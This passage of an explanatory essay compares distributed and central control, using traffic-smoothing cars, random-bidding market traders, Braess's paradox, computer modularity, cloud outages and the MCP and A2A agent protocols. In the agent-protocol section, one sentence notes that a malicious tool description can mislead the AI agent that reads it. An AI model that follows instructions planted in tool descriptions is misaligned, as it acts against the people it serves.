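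The trial did have a central controller, a program called the Speed Planner, which combined reports from the cars with commercial traffic data and sent the cars target speeds over the mobile network. Each car then chose its own speed, using the target and its sensors. The commercial data arrived about three minutes late, so the planner had to correct for the delay.

The cars did not remove the waves, and the researchers had not expected so few cars to do so. Lee and colleagues say only that the cars may have made the traffic as a whole more fuel-efficient. On 16 November, the controllers were active just 38 per cent of the time. This rose to 78 per cent the next day because the drivers were more comfortable with the system and the cars received traffic information more reliably.

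There were some signs that the controllers had an effect. On the first day, two cars with active controllers weakened a wave. It grew again as four cars with inactive controllers drove through it, and then several cars with active controllers weakened it again. An area of high fuel use that morning also coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all inactive. However, the traffic may have made the controllers inactive. On at least one of the cars, the controller could not be switched on below 20 miles an hour, and hard braking by the car ahead could switch it off.

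That car was a Toyota in the third of four lanes. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, followed it through one wave and compared the variance of speeds behind it with the variance over the 1400 metres ahead.

| Vehicles behind the Toyota, up to | Change in variance |
|---|---|
| 200 m | −58% |
| 400 m | −52% |
| 600 m | −52% |
| 800 m | −41% |
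| 1000 m | −22% |
| 1200 m | −11% |
| 1400 m | +5% |

In a lane without a controlled car, the wave continued through the whole stretch. This suggests that the Toyota made a difference, although one car in one wave can't show how typical the effect is. The effect was also smaller than on the ring, where the standard deviation fell by 81 per cent in the best period. The 52 per cent fall in variance on the road is a fall of about 31 per cent in standard deviation.

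Waves reappeared about 600 metres behind the Toyota. A controlled car on a ring meets the same wave repeatedly, because the cars behind it are also the cars ahead of it, but on a motorway there are always more drivers further back who can amplify a small change in speed. If each car takes up 20 metres of its lane, 600 metres holds 30 cars, so keeping all the traffic smooth would take about one controlled car in 30, evenly spaced in every lane and always active. The team expected its cars to make up 1 to 3 per cent of the traffic, and many of the cars' controllers were inactive.

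The right speed is also harder to find on a motorway. The ring's third controller could average its car's speed over a lap, but motorway conditions change along the road. Other drivers can move into the gap that a controlled car needs to absorb a wave, and their lane changes can set off new waves. Hayat and colleagues also found that the sensor sometimes lost the car ahead, which can happen on a hill or a curve. The controller might then overestimate the gap and speed up too much. If it relied on the last known speed of the car ahead instead, it could drive too slowly and fall so far behind that the radar never detected that car again. The team had to add a correction that gradually closes the gap.

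### Changing the road instead

Road authorities usually change the environment, using signals to hold back cars at motorway entrances, much as the Port Authority did at the Holland Tunnel, or signs that change the speed limit as traffic builds up. A new speed limit also changes a parameter in the rule of each driver who obeys it. Changing the limit does not require special cars, but Stern and colleagues point out that signs and signals are fixed in place and have little effect on waves that form between them. As an example of success, they cite a 5 per cent increase in a road's capacity.

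Interstate 24 has signs of this kind too. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system that learned by trial and error how to set their speed limits. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) fitted a traffic model to records from the road and estimated how much congestion speed control could have removed. Over eight congested days, the estimates ranged from 17 to 89 per cent, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle on a stretch of 5.6 kilometres. The length of the delays was a poor predictor of how much control could reduce them. An operator may therefore be able to control the same road much better on some days than on others with the same equipment.

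### Who else can use the lever

A method of steering a group that works for the operator may also work for an outsider. Han's birds follow the shill because they can't tell it from an ordinary bird, and Couzin's animals follow informed members without knowing who they are. Both groups would follow an intruder just as readily. On the ring, a speed setting only half a metre a second too high was enough to bring back the wave, so a driver who wanted to cause a jam would need only a small change in speed.

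For the motorway trial, the researchers decoded signals that the car makers keep secret. They fitted most of the cars with a circuit board that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons. They could also update the cars' software wirelessly, which let them change the controllers from one day to the next. An intruder with access to the updates or the Speed Planner might have been able to change how all 100 cars drove. The human driver in each car would have reduced the harm, as would a limit on one of the main controllers, which could not request a speed more than 5 miles an hour above the car's average over the previous second.

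Engineers can make robots check who is sending a signal, but birds can't do this, and a driver can't tell whether the car ahead is slowing to smooth traffic or disrupt it. Agents that ignored strangers would be harder for an intruder to mislead, but the operator could no longer steer them by adding a shill.

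## When does a distributed group do better than central control?

Since a leaderless group can be hard to steer, a designer should first ask whether a central controller would do better. The answer depends on what "better" means:

- *Task performance:* how much of the job gets done, and at what cost.
- *Robustness:* how much of that performance survives when parts fail.
- *Speed of adaptation:* how soon the system responds when conditions change.
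- *Cost of change:* how much work it takes to alter or extend the system.
- *Fairness:* how the benefits and burdens fall on the members.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. An ant colony can lose many ants and still find food, but Parunak points out that it sends out far more scouts than a planner with a map would need, and some of them starve.

### Knowledge that is hard to collect

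The best-known argument for distribution comes from economics. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that a planner can't simply calculate the best use of a country's resources, because nobody has all the facts. Many of the facts that matter concern a particular time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot know them, but official statistics leave them out.

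Prices let these people benefit from one another's knowledge. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive and its users make do with less. They don't need to know whether a mine closed or someone found a new use for tin.

Communication is much cheaper now than in 1945, so a centre can collect far more information. But the information may still arrive late, as the commercial traffic data did in the Nashville trial. People may also have reasons to lie. For example, a seller who expects a planner to set prices gains by overstating costs. Lying isn't a problem for a company that owns all its robots, so Hayek's argument is weaker in that case.

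Even if a central controller receives honest and timely reports, it may not be able to use them. Wolpert and Tumer (*A Survey of Collective Intelligence*, 1999) note that the controller's computer may be too slow to work out what every part should do, or that nobody may know which algorithm it should run. Their examples of systems that might do better without central control include groups of planetary rovers and communication networks.

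### Failures and repairs

Parunak warns that a central controller is a single point of failure. Suppose the controller is down 1 per cent of the time, and all work stops when it is down. If 100 independent agents replace it, each also down 1 per cent of the time, the average loss of work is still 1 per cent. But each failure now stops only a small part of the work, and the chance that ten or more agents are down at once is less than 1 in 10 million.

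This advantage depends on the group being able to do the job when some agents fail. If the job needs all 100, they can do it only 37 per cent of the time. The agents must also fail independently, which they won't if they share a faulty rule. And adding a backup makes a central controller more robust. Two independent controllers that are each out of action 1 per cent of the time are both out only 0.01 per cent of the time.

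Parunak also argues that distributed systems are cheaper to change. A central program tends to accumulate functions until it is hard to understand, while engineers can modify one agent without changing the others. In a system that changes often, the savings could outweigh somewhat worse performance. Parunak gives no figures, and the argument covers only changes to individual agents. If engineers change how agents exchange messages, they may have to update every agent, and old and new versions may not work together during the update.

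### Stable and changing conditions

Parunak concedes that in a stable environment, a well-tuned central system can outperform a distributed one, at least at first. If the agents learn, the distributed system will eventually become as efficient, though a strong competitor may drive it out of business first.

The case for distribution is therefore stronger where conditions keep changing. According to Parunak, engineers in several industries agree that a factory's daily schedule is usually obsolete less than an hour after work begins. Parunak's alternative is AARIA, a factory system in which each machine is an agent. A machine accepts a job for a range of times instead of a fixed time, and narrows the range as other jobs arrive. A machine with few jobs chooses its next one only when it becomes free.

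This comparison is a little unfair to central control, because a central computer could also draw up a new schedule every few minutes. Which system adapts faster depends on the kind of change. A machine that detects its own fault can react without waiting for instructions. But if 100 machines stand in a line and each takes a second to pass on a message, a message from one end takes 99 seconds to reach the other. A central computer connected to all of them could spread it in about two seconds.

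### Traders that bid at random

An experiment with markets had a surprising result about how much of a group's performance comes from its members' abilities and how much from the rules that connect them.

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on the subject at Carnegie Mellon University. The students traded in a *double auction*, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. Each buyer knew what a unit was worth to them and each seller knew what it cost, but nobody knew anyone else's figures. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder for one to compete against.

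In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that the trading program he and Dhananjay Gode wrote had one line of code. A buyer bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value, and a seller asked for a random amount between the unit's cost and $200. The program had no memory and did not learn. When 12 copies traded with one another, they did so well that Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in the software.

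Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, measured *allocative efficiency*, the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible. In a survey of such experiments, Duffy reports averages of 98.7 per cent for random traders that could not trade at a loss and 97.6 per cent for people. Random traders that could trade at a loss reached 78.3 per cent.

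The auction's rules explain much of this. Suppose a seller has one unit that cost nothing. It is worth 100 to Ann and less to Bob, so the total profit is largest if Ann gets it. Each bids a random amount up to what the unit is worth to them, and the higher bid wins.

| Value to Bob | Chance that Bob wins | Loss if Bob wins | Average loss in the auction | Average loss if they draw lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
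| 10 | 5% | 90 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 50 | 25% | 50 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 90 | 45% | 10 | 4.5 | 5 |

Bob can rarely bid enough to win a unit that is worth little to him. If he wins often, the unit must be worth almost as much to him as to Ann, so little is lost when he gets it. Neither has to think about this, because it follows from giving the unit to the higher bidder.

With a very large number of Bobs, the highest of their bids is close to their value, v. One of them then wins with a probability of about v per cent, and the loss when this happens is 100 − v. The average loss peaks at 25, when v is 50, so efficiency can't fall below 75 per cent on average. It could be close to zero if the bidders drew lots. Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 81 per cent when sellers also compete by posting asking prices.

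### How much credit the rules deserve

Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. The organisers can stop buyers from spending money they don't have, but they don't know what a unit is worth to each buyer, so they can't stop anyone from paying more than that. Refusing to trade at a loss is the trader's own choice, and it raised efficiency from 78.3 to 98.7 per cent. These random traders are usually called "zero-intelligence", but their success depends on each trader's knowledge of its own costs or values as well as on the auction's rules.

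Small changes to a market's rules can also greatly affect its efficiency. Gode and Sunder cancelled all outstanding bids and asking prices after each trade, so the remaining traders could draw new random prices. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, ran a similar market with 200 random traders. Average efficiency was 91.0 per cent with Gode and Sunder's rule, but only 49.7 per cent when each trader got one chance to name a price that stayed in force. Less drastic ways of letting traders try again worked about as well as cancelling everything.

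Efficiency also doesn't measure who gets the profit, which depends on prices. In theory, competition brings the price to its *equilibrium*, where buyers want exactly as many units as sellers want to sell. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that random traders' average price can be far from this level when supply and demand are not symmetrical. If many sellers can each supply units at a cost of 50, and together they have more than buyers want, the equilibrium price is 50. But random sellers ask for anything between 50 and 200, so the average price is bound to be higher. The total profit may still be close to its maximum, but sellers get money that competition would have left with buyers.

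To improve on random traders, Cliff and Bruten designed traders that learn a little, adjusting their profit margins in response to recent bids and trades. Groups of these traders came much closer to the prices that people produce. Gjerstad and Shachat add that random traders' prices never really settle, even where their average is about right. In their comparison, the typical standard deviation of prices was 8.53 for random traders and 1.70 for people.

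The same auction can badly misprice other goods. Duffy and Ünver simulated trade in an asset that pays dividends for a fixed number of periods, so its value falls over time. Their traders chose prices partly at random but leaned towards the previous period's average price. The price rose well above the asset's value and then crashed, much as it does when inexperienced people trade such assets in a laboratory. The traders' errors didn't cancel out, because every trader leaned towards the same past price.

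### A shortcut that slows everyone down

The random traders do well because a trade that benefits both sides usually adds to the group's total gain. In other groups, agents can gain at the expense of everyone else. In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow down all the traffic when each driver chooses the fastest route for themselves, even if it delays others.

Suppose 600 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning by one of two routes. The northern route begins with a narrow road and ends with a wide one, and the southern route begins with a wide road and ends with a narrow one. A wide road always takes 30 minutes, while a narrow road takes one minute for every 20 drivers who use it. The drivers divide equally between the routes, so each narrow road takes 15 minutes and every journey takes 45 minutes.

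The city then builds a shortcut from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one. It is so short that driving it takes almost no time. The first driver to use it takes both narrow roads and arrives in 30 minutes, and others follow.

| Drivers using the shortcut | Old routes (minutes) | Route with shortcut (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 30 | 45 |
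| 200 | 50 | 40 | 46.7 |
| 400 | 55 | 50 | 51.7 |
| 600 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The shortcut is faster than the old routes until everyone uses it, and by then every journey takes an hour. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, because a wide road takes just as long as a crowded narrow one. A central controller could restore the 45-minute journey by closing the shortcut.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that, in a road network of any size or layout, if the delay on every road rises in a straight line with traffic, drivers who each choose their own fastest route have an average journey time at most 4/3 of the lowest possible. The example reaches this limit, since 60 is 4/3 of 45. Central control of such a network can therefore cut the average journey time by at most a quarter, which helps an operator judge whether a controller is worth its cost.

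The limit no longer applies if delays rise more steeply. Suppose one road always takes an hour, while another takes an hour multiplied by the tenth power of the share of drivers on it. Everyone chooses the second road, because it is never slower, and everyone takes an hour. If a controller sent 21 per cent of drivers to the first road, the rest would arrive in under six minutes and the average would fall to about 17 minutes. The drivers on the first road would still take an hour, so the controller would have to make drivers take turns for the arrangement to be fair.

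Tolls can sometimes achieve the same result without telling anyone where to go. When 300 drivers use a narrow road, one more driver delays each of them by three seconds, or 15 minutes in total. If each narrow road has a toll that drivers value at 15 minutes of their time, the shortcut no longer has any advantage and they return to the old routes. But each driver now pays a toll worth 15 minutes on top of a 45-minute journey, so they are no better off than when the journey took an hour. They gain only if the operator gives the money back or spends it on something they value.

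Designers of artificial agents can choose what each agent tries to achieve, so they may not need tolls. But rewarding every agent for the whole group's performance doesn't work well in large groups. Wolpert and Tumer explain that an agent learning from such a reward can't tell how its own actions affected the result, because the combined effects of all the other agents are much larger. The agent needs a reward that reflects its own contribution, much as the toll reflects the delay one driver causes.

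### When more ability makes the group worse

Cliff and Bruten's traders improved when they learned a little, but several studies have found a point beyond which a group does worse if its members can remember more, hear more or act faster.

Ants sorting their nest are one example. In a model that Parunak describes, an ant carrying an egg is more likely to drop it if many of the objects it recently passed were eggs. With a memory of about ten steps, the ant tends to drop eggs near other eggs. If its memory covers the entire nest, its record is the same everywhere, so it is equally likely to drop the egg anywhere, and the nest stays unsorted.

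Quanta Magazine's *Smarter Parts Make Collective Systems Too Stubborn* reports a similar result from a model by Neil Johnson, Pedro Manrique and colleagues. The model was inspired by fly larvae, whose body segments respond separately to temperature and together turn the animal. In the model, a group of agents tries to reach a target without communicating. Each agent repeatedly chooses left or right based on whether the group's past moves brought the group closer. Every agent has a few strategies and uses whichever has worked best.

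Agents that remembered only one or two outcomes often made the same choice, and the group zigzagged. If a strategy is a table that gives "left" or "right" for each possible record of outcomes, there are only four strategies with a memory of one outcome and 16 with a memory of two, so many agents will have the same ones. With a memory of five, there are more than 4 billion. Agents that remembered seven or more outcomes treated a few bad results as exceptions and kept to their old strategies, so the group was slow to turn. A memory of about five outcomes worked best, though larger groups needed slightly more. These numbers come from one abstract model, so they are not a guide to how much memory a real robot should have.

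More communication can also make a group slower to adapt. In 2021 Mohamed Talamali and colleagues reported experiments in which robots had to agree on the best available option and switch if a better one appeared. In simulations and in tests with 50 Kilobots, the swarm adapted better when its robots had a shorter communication range. A robot that discovers a better option is at first in a tiny minority. If it receives messages from the whole swarm, it soon returns to the majority's option. With fewer contacts, it is more likely to keep the new option long enough to pass it on. When nothing has changed, however, a short range slows the spread of information that every robot needs.

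Speed can be a disadvantage in markets. In *Speed traps*, Peng, Shachat and colleagues (2023) had students trade with programs of Cliff and Bruten's type. Fast programs tried to post a price about once a second, and slow ones about every five seconds. Fast buyers earned more than human buyers when people and programs were evenly mixed on both sides of the market. When a program was the only seller, it could in theory have taken 1870 of the 2110 available points of profit, but the fast version got very little because it lowered its price too quickly. Slow programs often did as well as people or better, but they also ignored rejected offers, so speed alone may not explain why their results differed from those of the fast programs. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Cartlidge and colleagues in which programs that acted too quickly made the whole market less efficient.

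### Conditions that favour a distributed group

A distributed group is likely to do better than a central controller if most of these conditions hold:

- The important information is local and would be out of date by the time a centre could collect it and reply.
- Agents can replace one another and are unlikely to fail together.
- Conditions change too often for a carefully optimised plan to stay useful.
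- Actions that benefit one agent usually benefit the group, or the rules can make them do so.
- Agents differ enough in what they know or how they react that they don't all make the same mistake at once.

A factory that makes one product on a fixed line meets few of these conditions, and its owner would probably do better with a central plan and a backup controller. Fairness needs a separate check in either case, because a highly efficient group can still leave some members with very little.

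## Do competition and technical standards push systems away from central control?

A designer who prefers central control may not be able to keep it. One common argument holds that competition breaks up centrally designed systems whatever their designers want. It has four steps:

1. Someone publishes a technical standard, a rule for how the parts of a system connect.
2. Independent makers compete to produce each part.
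3. Buyers replace worse parts with better ones without anyone's permission.
4. The original designer loses control of the whole.

The history of computing supports the first three steps better than the fourth.

### A computer that other firms could add to

In the early 1960s, customers who bought a new computer often had to rewrite their programs for it. Engineers had to design each new system "from the ground up", as Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark wrote in their book *Design Rules* (quoted in Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000). IBM responded with the System/360, a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs.

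IBM divided the design into *modules*, parts whose insides can change without affecting the others. *Design rules* fixed how the modules connected. According to The Innovation Show, which interviewed Baldwin, such rules let people who had no part in the original design build things that work with it.

IBM wrote the rules for its own engineers, but other firms began to use the same connections to sell devices that plugged into IBM's computers. IBM could not stop them in advance because the connections were too simple to patent. It sued and won most of the disputes, but by then its rivals had established themselves and customers expected open connections. By 1980 more than 200 new firms had entered the industry, and 80 per cent of them made modules rather than whole systems.

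The System/360 is a single case, and IBM also had the government to worry about. *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow* examines the antitrust case that the United States brought against IBM in 1969 and dropped in 1982, and challenges the usual account that competitors simply beat the company. A company facing such a case has reason to compete less aggressively with small rivals. The System/360 therefore shows that outsiders can enter a modular industry, but not that they would have survived if IBM had been free to fight them.

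### Why many small trials beat one large one

Baldwin and Clark also made a mathematical argument for modules. Suppose a computer has four parts. Each attempt to redesign a part is equally likely to make the computer 10 points better or worse, and engineers can find out which only by testing the new design.

If the parts depend on one another so closely that engineers must replace all four together, the computer gains 40 points when every attempt succeeds (1 chance in 16) and 20 points when three succeed (4 chances in 16). Otherwise the engineers keep the old computer. The average gain is (40 + 4 × 20)/16, or 7.5 points. If they can replace each part separately, they keep only the successes. Each part then gains 5 points on average, and the computer gains 20.

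The engineers can also try several times and keep the best result.

| Attempts | Average gain, whole computer at once | Average gain, each part separately |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 13.0 | 30 |
| 4 | 20.1 | 37.5 |
| 10 | 29.0 | 40.0 |

Four complete redesigns achieve only about as much as one attempt at each part, with four times the work.

Gamba and Fusari (2009), in *Valuing modularity as a real option*, explain that Baldwin and Clark's own model used normal distributions (bell curves) instead of coin tosses. If a redesign of the whole changes its value by an amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one attempt gains about 0.4σ on average, since the engineers can always keep the old design. Now split the system into j equal, independent parts. Each has a standard deviation of σ/√j, so one attempt at each gains

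j × 0.4σ/√j = 0.4σ√j

With 25 parts, the gain is five times as large as for the whole, and further attempts increase it. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, write Q(k) for the expected best result of k parallel attempts.

Modularity also has drawbacks. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) subtracts the cost of creating the modular design and accounts for the cost of each experiment and how "visible" a module is to the rest of the system. If the standard connections in the four-part computer slowed it by 15 points, one attempt at each part would leave a gain of only 5, less than the 7.5 from redesigning everything. Some improvements require changes on both sides of a connection, which separate makers can't easily arrange. Nobody has found a reliable way to estimate σ for a real design, so a firm can't use the formula to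 decide in advance.

The calculation also doesn't depend on who makes the attempts. IBM could have assigned ten of its own teams to each part and kept control of the whole. Outsiders add more attempts at their own expense, including some that IBM would have refused to pay for. That is a good reason for a designer to open a system, but a designer who can afford enough attempts may prefer to keep it closed.

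### A network that leaves the work to its ends

A standard that covers only a few functions leaves more room for independent makers. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) gives a technical reason to keep the middle of a network simple.

Their main example is sending a file from computer A to computer B. The disk may misread the file, a program may copy it wrongly, either computer may crash, or the network may lose a packet (one of the small pieces in which data travels). A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the lost packets, so the two computers need their own check. After storing the file, B reads it back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a number that will almost certainly differ if the file has changed) and sends the checksum to A. If it doesn't match the original's checksum, A sends the file again. This check also catches the network's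 errors, so a perfect network would only reduce the number of repeats.

Programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology assumed that their network was reliable. It checked each packet as it travelled between gateway computers, but not while a gateway was storing it. One faulty gateway swapped two bytes about once in every million, and the programmers ended up correcting parts of an operating system by hand from old listings.

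Saltzer and colleagues concluded that the network should still fix most losses, because that saves time, but does not have to fix all of them. If the network lost one packet in 100 and fixed none of the losses, a file of 100 packets would arrive complete 37 per cent of the time, but a file of 1000 packets would do so only about once in 23,000 attempts.

A network that only carries packets works the same way whatever the packets are for, so two people can run a new application on their own computers without asking the network's operator to change anything. This is part of what Nottingham calls "permissionless innovation" in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*. If the two people also encrypt their messages, the operator can't read them and will find it harder to favour one service over another.

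However, the end-to-end argument is about where a function can work correctly, not who owns the ends. When someone watches a video or searches the web, one end is their own computer and the other is often a server owned by a very large company. Although the network's operator has less power than it might have had, the company that owns the server may have more.

### Programs that decide and programs that trade

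The internal organization of software has also moved away from central control. Parunak describes the history of software as a series of steps in which each unit of a program took over something that had been outside it.

| Style of program | Instructions | Stored values | Decision when to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large program | Outside the unit | Outside | Outside |
| Subroutines | Inside | Outside | Outside |
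| Objects | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Agents | Inside | Inside | Inside |

A subroutine is a set of instructions that runs when another part of the program calls it. An object also holds its own data, but still runs only when it receives a message. Parunak attributes these changes to the difficulty of managing large programs, rather than to competition between firms. One company can own every agent in a system, so the trend towards distributed work does not necessarily decentralise authority.

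In 1988 Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed using competition inside the computer as well. *Markets and Computation* describes "agoric" systems, from the Greek word for a marketplace, in which programs buy processor time and storage from whoever owns the machines. Each program passes its costs on to the programs or people it serves, and may add a royalty for its author. Miller and Drexler apply Hayek's argument to software, reasoning that thousands of programmers know what their own programs need and no operating system can collect all that knowledge.

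One of its examples has two machines and two tasks. The better machine is faster and has special hardware for numerical work. An urgent theorem-proving task would run somewhat better on it, while a less urgent simulation badly needs it. Suppose the results are worth these amounts to their users:

| | On the better machine | On the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem prover | 12 | 10 |
| Simulation | 9 | 1 |

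A scheduler that assigns machines by urgency gives the better machine to the theorem prover, for a total value of 13. In a market, the simulation would get the better machine, because it would pay up to 8 more for it and the theorem prover only 2 more. The total value would then be 19.

Miller and Drexler expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because negotiating and keeping accounts for a very small task would take more computing time than the task itself. Human firms exist for a similar reason, since an employer doesn't have to bargain with employees over every instruction. Miller and Drexler gave three reasons why nobody had built such a system yet: small systems did not justify the overhead, programmers had found other ways to manage larger programs, and the big research networks did not operate for profit.

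Miller and Drexler suggested that software owners keep programs on guarded machines, let customers use them over a network, and charge for use instead of selling copies. Cloud providers now sell computing in much this way. Miller and Drexler also thought that charging for use would make it easy to change suppliers, because customers would no longer have paid a large sum for a copy. But the purchase price was only one of the things that tied customers to a supplier, and in 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold more than half of the world's cloud infrastructure.

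### Why customers gather around one provider

*Economies of scale* are one reason. A service that costs a million dollars a year to run, however many people use it, costs $1000 per customer with 1000 customers and $1 per customer with a million. A standard lets a small firm enter the market but does not reduce the yearly running cost.

*Network effects* can also concentrate users in one service. Suppose 60 people use one chat service and 40 use another, and the two don't connect. A newcomer can reach more people by joining the larger one, which then becomes more attractive to the next newcomer. If both services follow a common standard and connect, a newcomer can reach all 100 people from either, so the larger service loses this advantage.

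But providers don't have to connect. XMPP is a published standard for chat that lets people on different services talk to each other. Nottingham reports that many of its largest operators used the standard but cut their users off from people on other services. An operator with 60 of the 100 users has little reason to let a rival offer access to those 60.

Email providers exchange mail with one another, and anyone may run a mail server, but fewer people find it worthwhile because defences against junk mail have made servers much harder to run. The large providers also decide for themselves what counts as junk. If one of them rejects mail from a small server, that server's users lose contact with a large share of their correspondents and its operator can do little about it, while the large provider is hardly affected.

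A single provider is often more convenient too. It can employ security specialists and add a feature by updating its own software, whereas a decentralised service may need dozens of organisations to agree. Customers also spend time learning a product, and some of what they learn doesn't apply to other products.

### Whoever controls the connection

Even when many firms compete to make the parts, one firm may control how they connect. IBM built its first personal computer, in 1981, around a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft. Other manufacturers soon made machines that ran the same programs, and IBM lost control of the PC, which fits the four-step argument. But programmers had written their software for Microsoft's system and Intel's processors. A manufacturer could change the case, the screen or the disk, but it could not change the operating system without losing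 its customers' programs. Control passed to Microsoft and Intel because everything else had to work with their parts.

A published standard can also lead to central control if people can extend it. Nottingham gives the example of SOAP, a standard for exchanging messages between programs. It was so flexible, and did so little by itself, that vendors could require their own extensions, which favoured the vendors with the most customers. A very detailed standard can also concentrate control. Web standards are so detailed that few organisations can afford to build a complete browser, so users have few to choose from.

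### What a standards body can do

RFC 9518, which Nottingham wrote in 2023 for the engineers who design Internet protocols, defines centralisation as the ability of one entity or a small group to exclusively observe, capture, control or profit from the use of some Internet function. Its main claim is that decentralised standards may be necessary to avoid centralisation but are not sufficient.

A standards body could refuse to approve protocols that allow centralised services, but that would rule out almost every important Internet protocol, including those that carry web pages. And because standards are voluntary, a company could use such a protocol without approval. Efforts to decentralise one function also tend to concentrate control elsewhere. Many cryptocurrencies, for example, have no central bank, but a few participants hold much of the voting or mining power.

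Some functions need a centre. If two organisations could each hand out the same Internet address, messages would go to the wrong place. Internet names likewise depend on a single agreed list at the top. The remedy in such cases is to govern the centre, as with the list of names, which is overseen by a body with representatives of governments, companies and users. Such bodies are hard to set up, and the interests they oversee may come to control them.

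Nottingham does think standards bodies can help in some ways. They can write standards for functions that one company now keeps to itself, and make them complete enough for users to switch providers without losing much. They can limit what an intermediary can see or change. They can also supply the technical rules when a government requires services to connect, as the European Union's Digital Markets Act does for some large platforms, which could otherwise choose not to adopt a standard.

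These are one engineer's views, not a consensus of the people who write Internet standards. They rest on examples rather than measurements, so they can't show how often standards fail to prevent centralisation. But the examples do show that an open standard is not enough to prevent it.

### Many machines, one mistake

Three failures in late 2025 showed that a service running on a huge number of machines can still stop all at once. On 20 October, Amazon's DynamoDB database became unreachable in the company's Northern Virginia region. Three copies of a program, in separate data centres, kept the database's network addresses up to date. One copy ran late and wrote an old list of addresses over a newer one. Another copy then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left the database with no address at all. The copies were meant to protect against failure, but they followed the same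 flawed procedure. Other Amazon services relied on the database, and applications such as Signal and Snapchat relied on those services.

On 29 October a faulty configuration change at Microsoft disrupted its office software and Xbox. On 18 November Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, sent its machines a configuration file about twice the normal size. The file exceeded a limit in the software and crashed it on machines around the world.

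Nottingham had warned two years earlier that failures like these could happen because a large provider's machines share code and control systems. The harm depends on how easily customers can switch to another provider or use two at once.

A customer may have good reason to rely on a single cloud. Suppose a website needs five outside services, and each is down for 0.1 per cent of the time, or about nine hours a year. The website is down for about 44 hours a year if the services run on five different clouds and fail independently, but only nine if they all run on the same cloud and always fail together. Choosing one cloud therefore improves each website's own service, but if every website chooses the same one, they are all down in the same nine hours. Using two clouds, each able to run all five services, would be better for the website and for everyone else, but it costs more.

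### Protocols that connect AI agents

The same questions now arise for AI agents that run on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents can search files, send messages or run programs only if they are connected to the right tools. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a standard for such connections. A tool's maker sets up a server that lists what the tool can do and what information it needs. An AI application gives this list to the model, passes the model's tool requests to the server and returns the results. *Agent2Agent* (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents find one another and hand over tasks.

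Such standards save programmers a lot of work. Connecting ten applications to 20 tools might otherwise take 200 separate connectors, one for each pair. With a common protocol it takes only 30, one for each application and each tool. A small firm can then make a tool that works with every application that supports the protocol.

Anthropic no longer owns MCP. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts shared software projects, announced a new body to look after it, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed their own projects to the new body. MCP Directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* reports that contributions to MCP carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy and change the work. Anyone who objected to a decision by the Agentic AI Foundation could therefore publish a rival version, but it would be of little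 use unless applications and tools adopted it. Google had already handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025.

Large companies have the most say in the new body. SD Times' *Linux Foundation forms Agentic AI Foundation* lists its eight "platinum" members as Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They get seats on the governing board, voting rights, and a say in budgets and new projects, according to the technology news site The Stack. The group includes the three largest cloud providers and several makers of leading AI models. The board's chair, Nalley, also works for Amazon's cloud business (Nalley 2026, *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*). No one company can dictate to the rest, which is an improvement on ownership by Anthropic alone. But a small group can still centralise a function, by Nottingham's definition.

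Interest in the protocols grew quickly. In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 97 new members, including Huawei, JPMorgan Chase and American Express. Membership shows that companies want to influence or support the standards, but not how many agents use them or whether anyone has used them to change suppliers.

Changing suppliers may be hard even with a common protocol. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (Beheshti, Chang and colleagues, 2026) calls MCP and A2A "scaffolds, not foundations" and points out that agents describe their abilities in ordinary language that is neither verified nor binding. When IBM's customers replaced a disk drive, the new one either worked with the computer or didn't. Two agents that both offer to "review a contract" may connect equally well but give very different reviews, so a buyer has to test the replacement on real work. A malicious tool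 description can also mislead the agent that reads it. Both problems give buyers a reason to stay with a few suppliers they trust, even though the protocol lets them connect to anyone. The paper also warns that incompatible frameworks may divide the field, leaving no common interface to compete over.

So far MCP and A2A have spread connections more clearly than control. A company that connects one model to 20 tools from 20 makers can replace any of the tools, but it still depends on the model's owner, who can raise the price, change how the model behaves or withdraw it. The maker of the AI application can also refuse to connect to a particular tool. MCP reduces the dependence somewhat, because the company can keep its 20 connections if it changes models. It would still have to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests, and it can find out how much work that takes only by trying a second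 model before the first becomes unavailable.

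## What happened to the Internet, power grids and markets built from fixed local rules?

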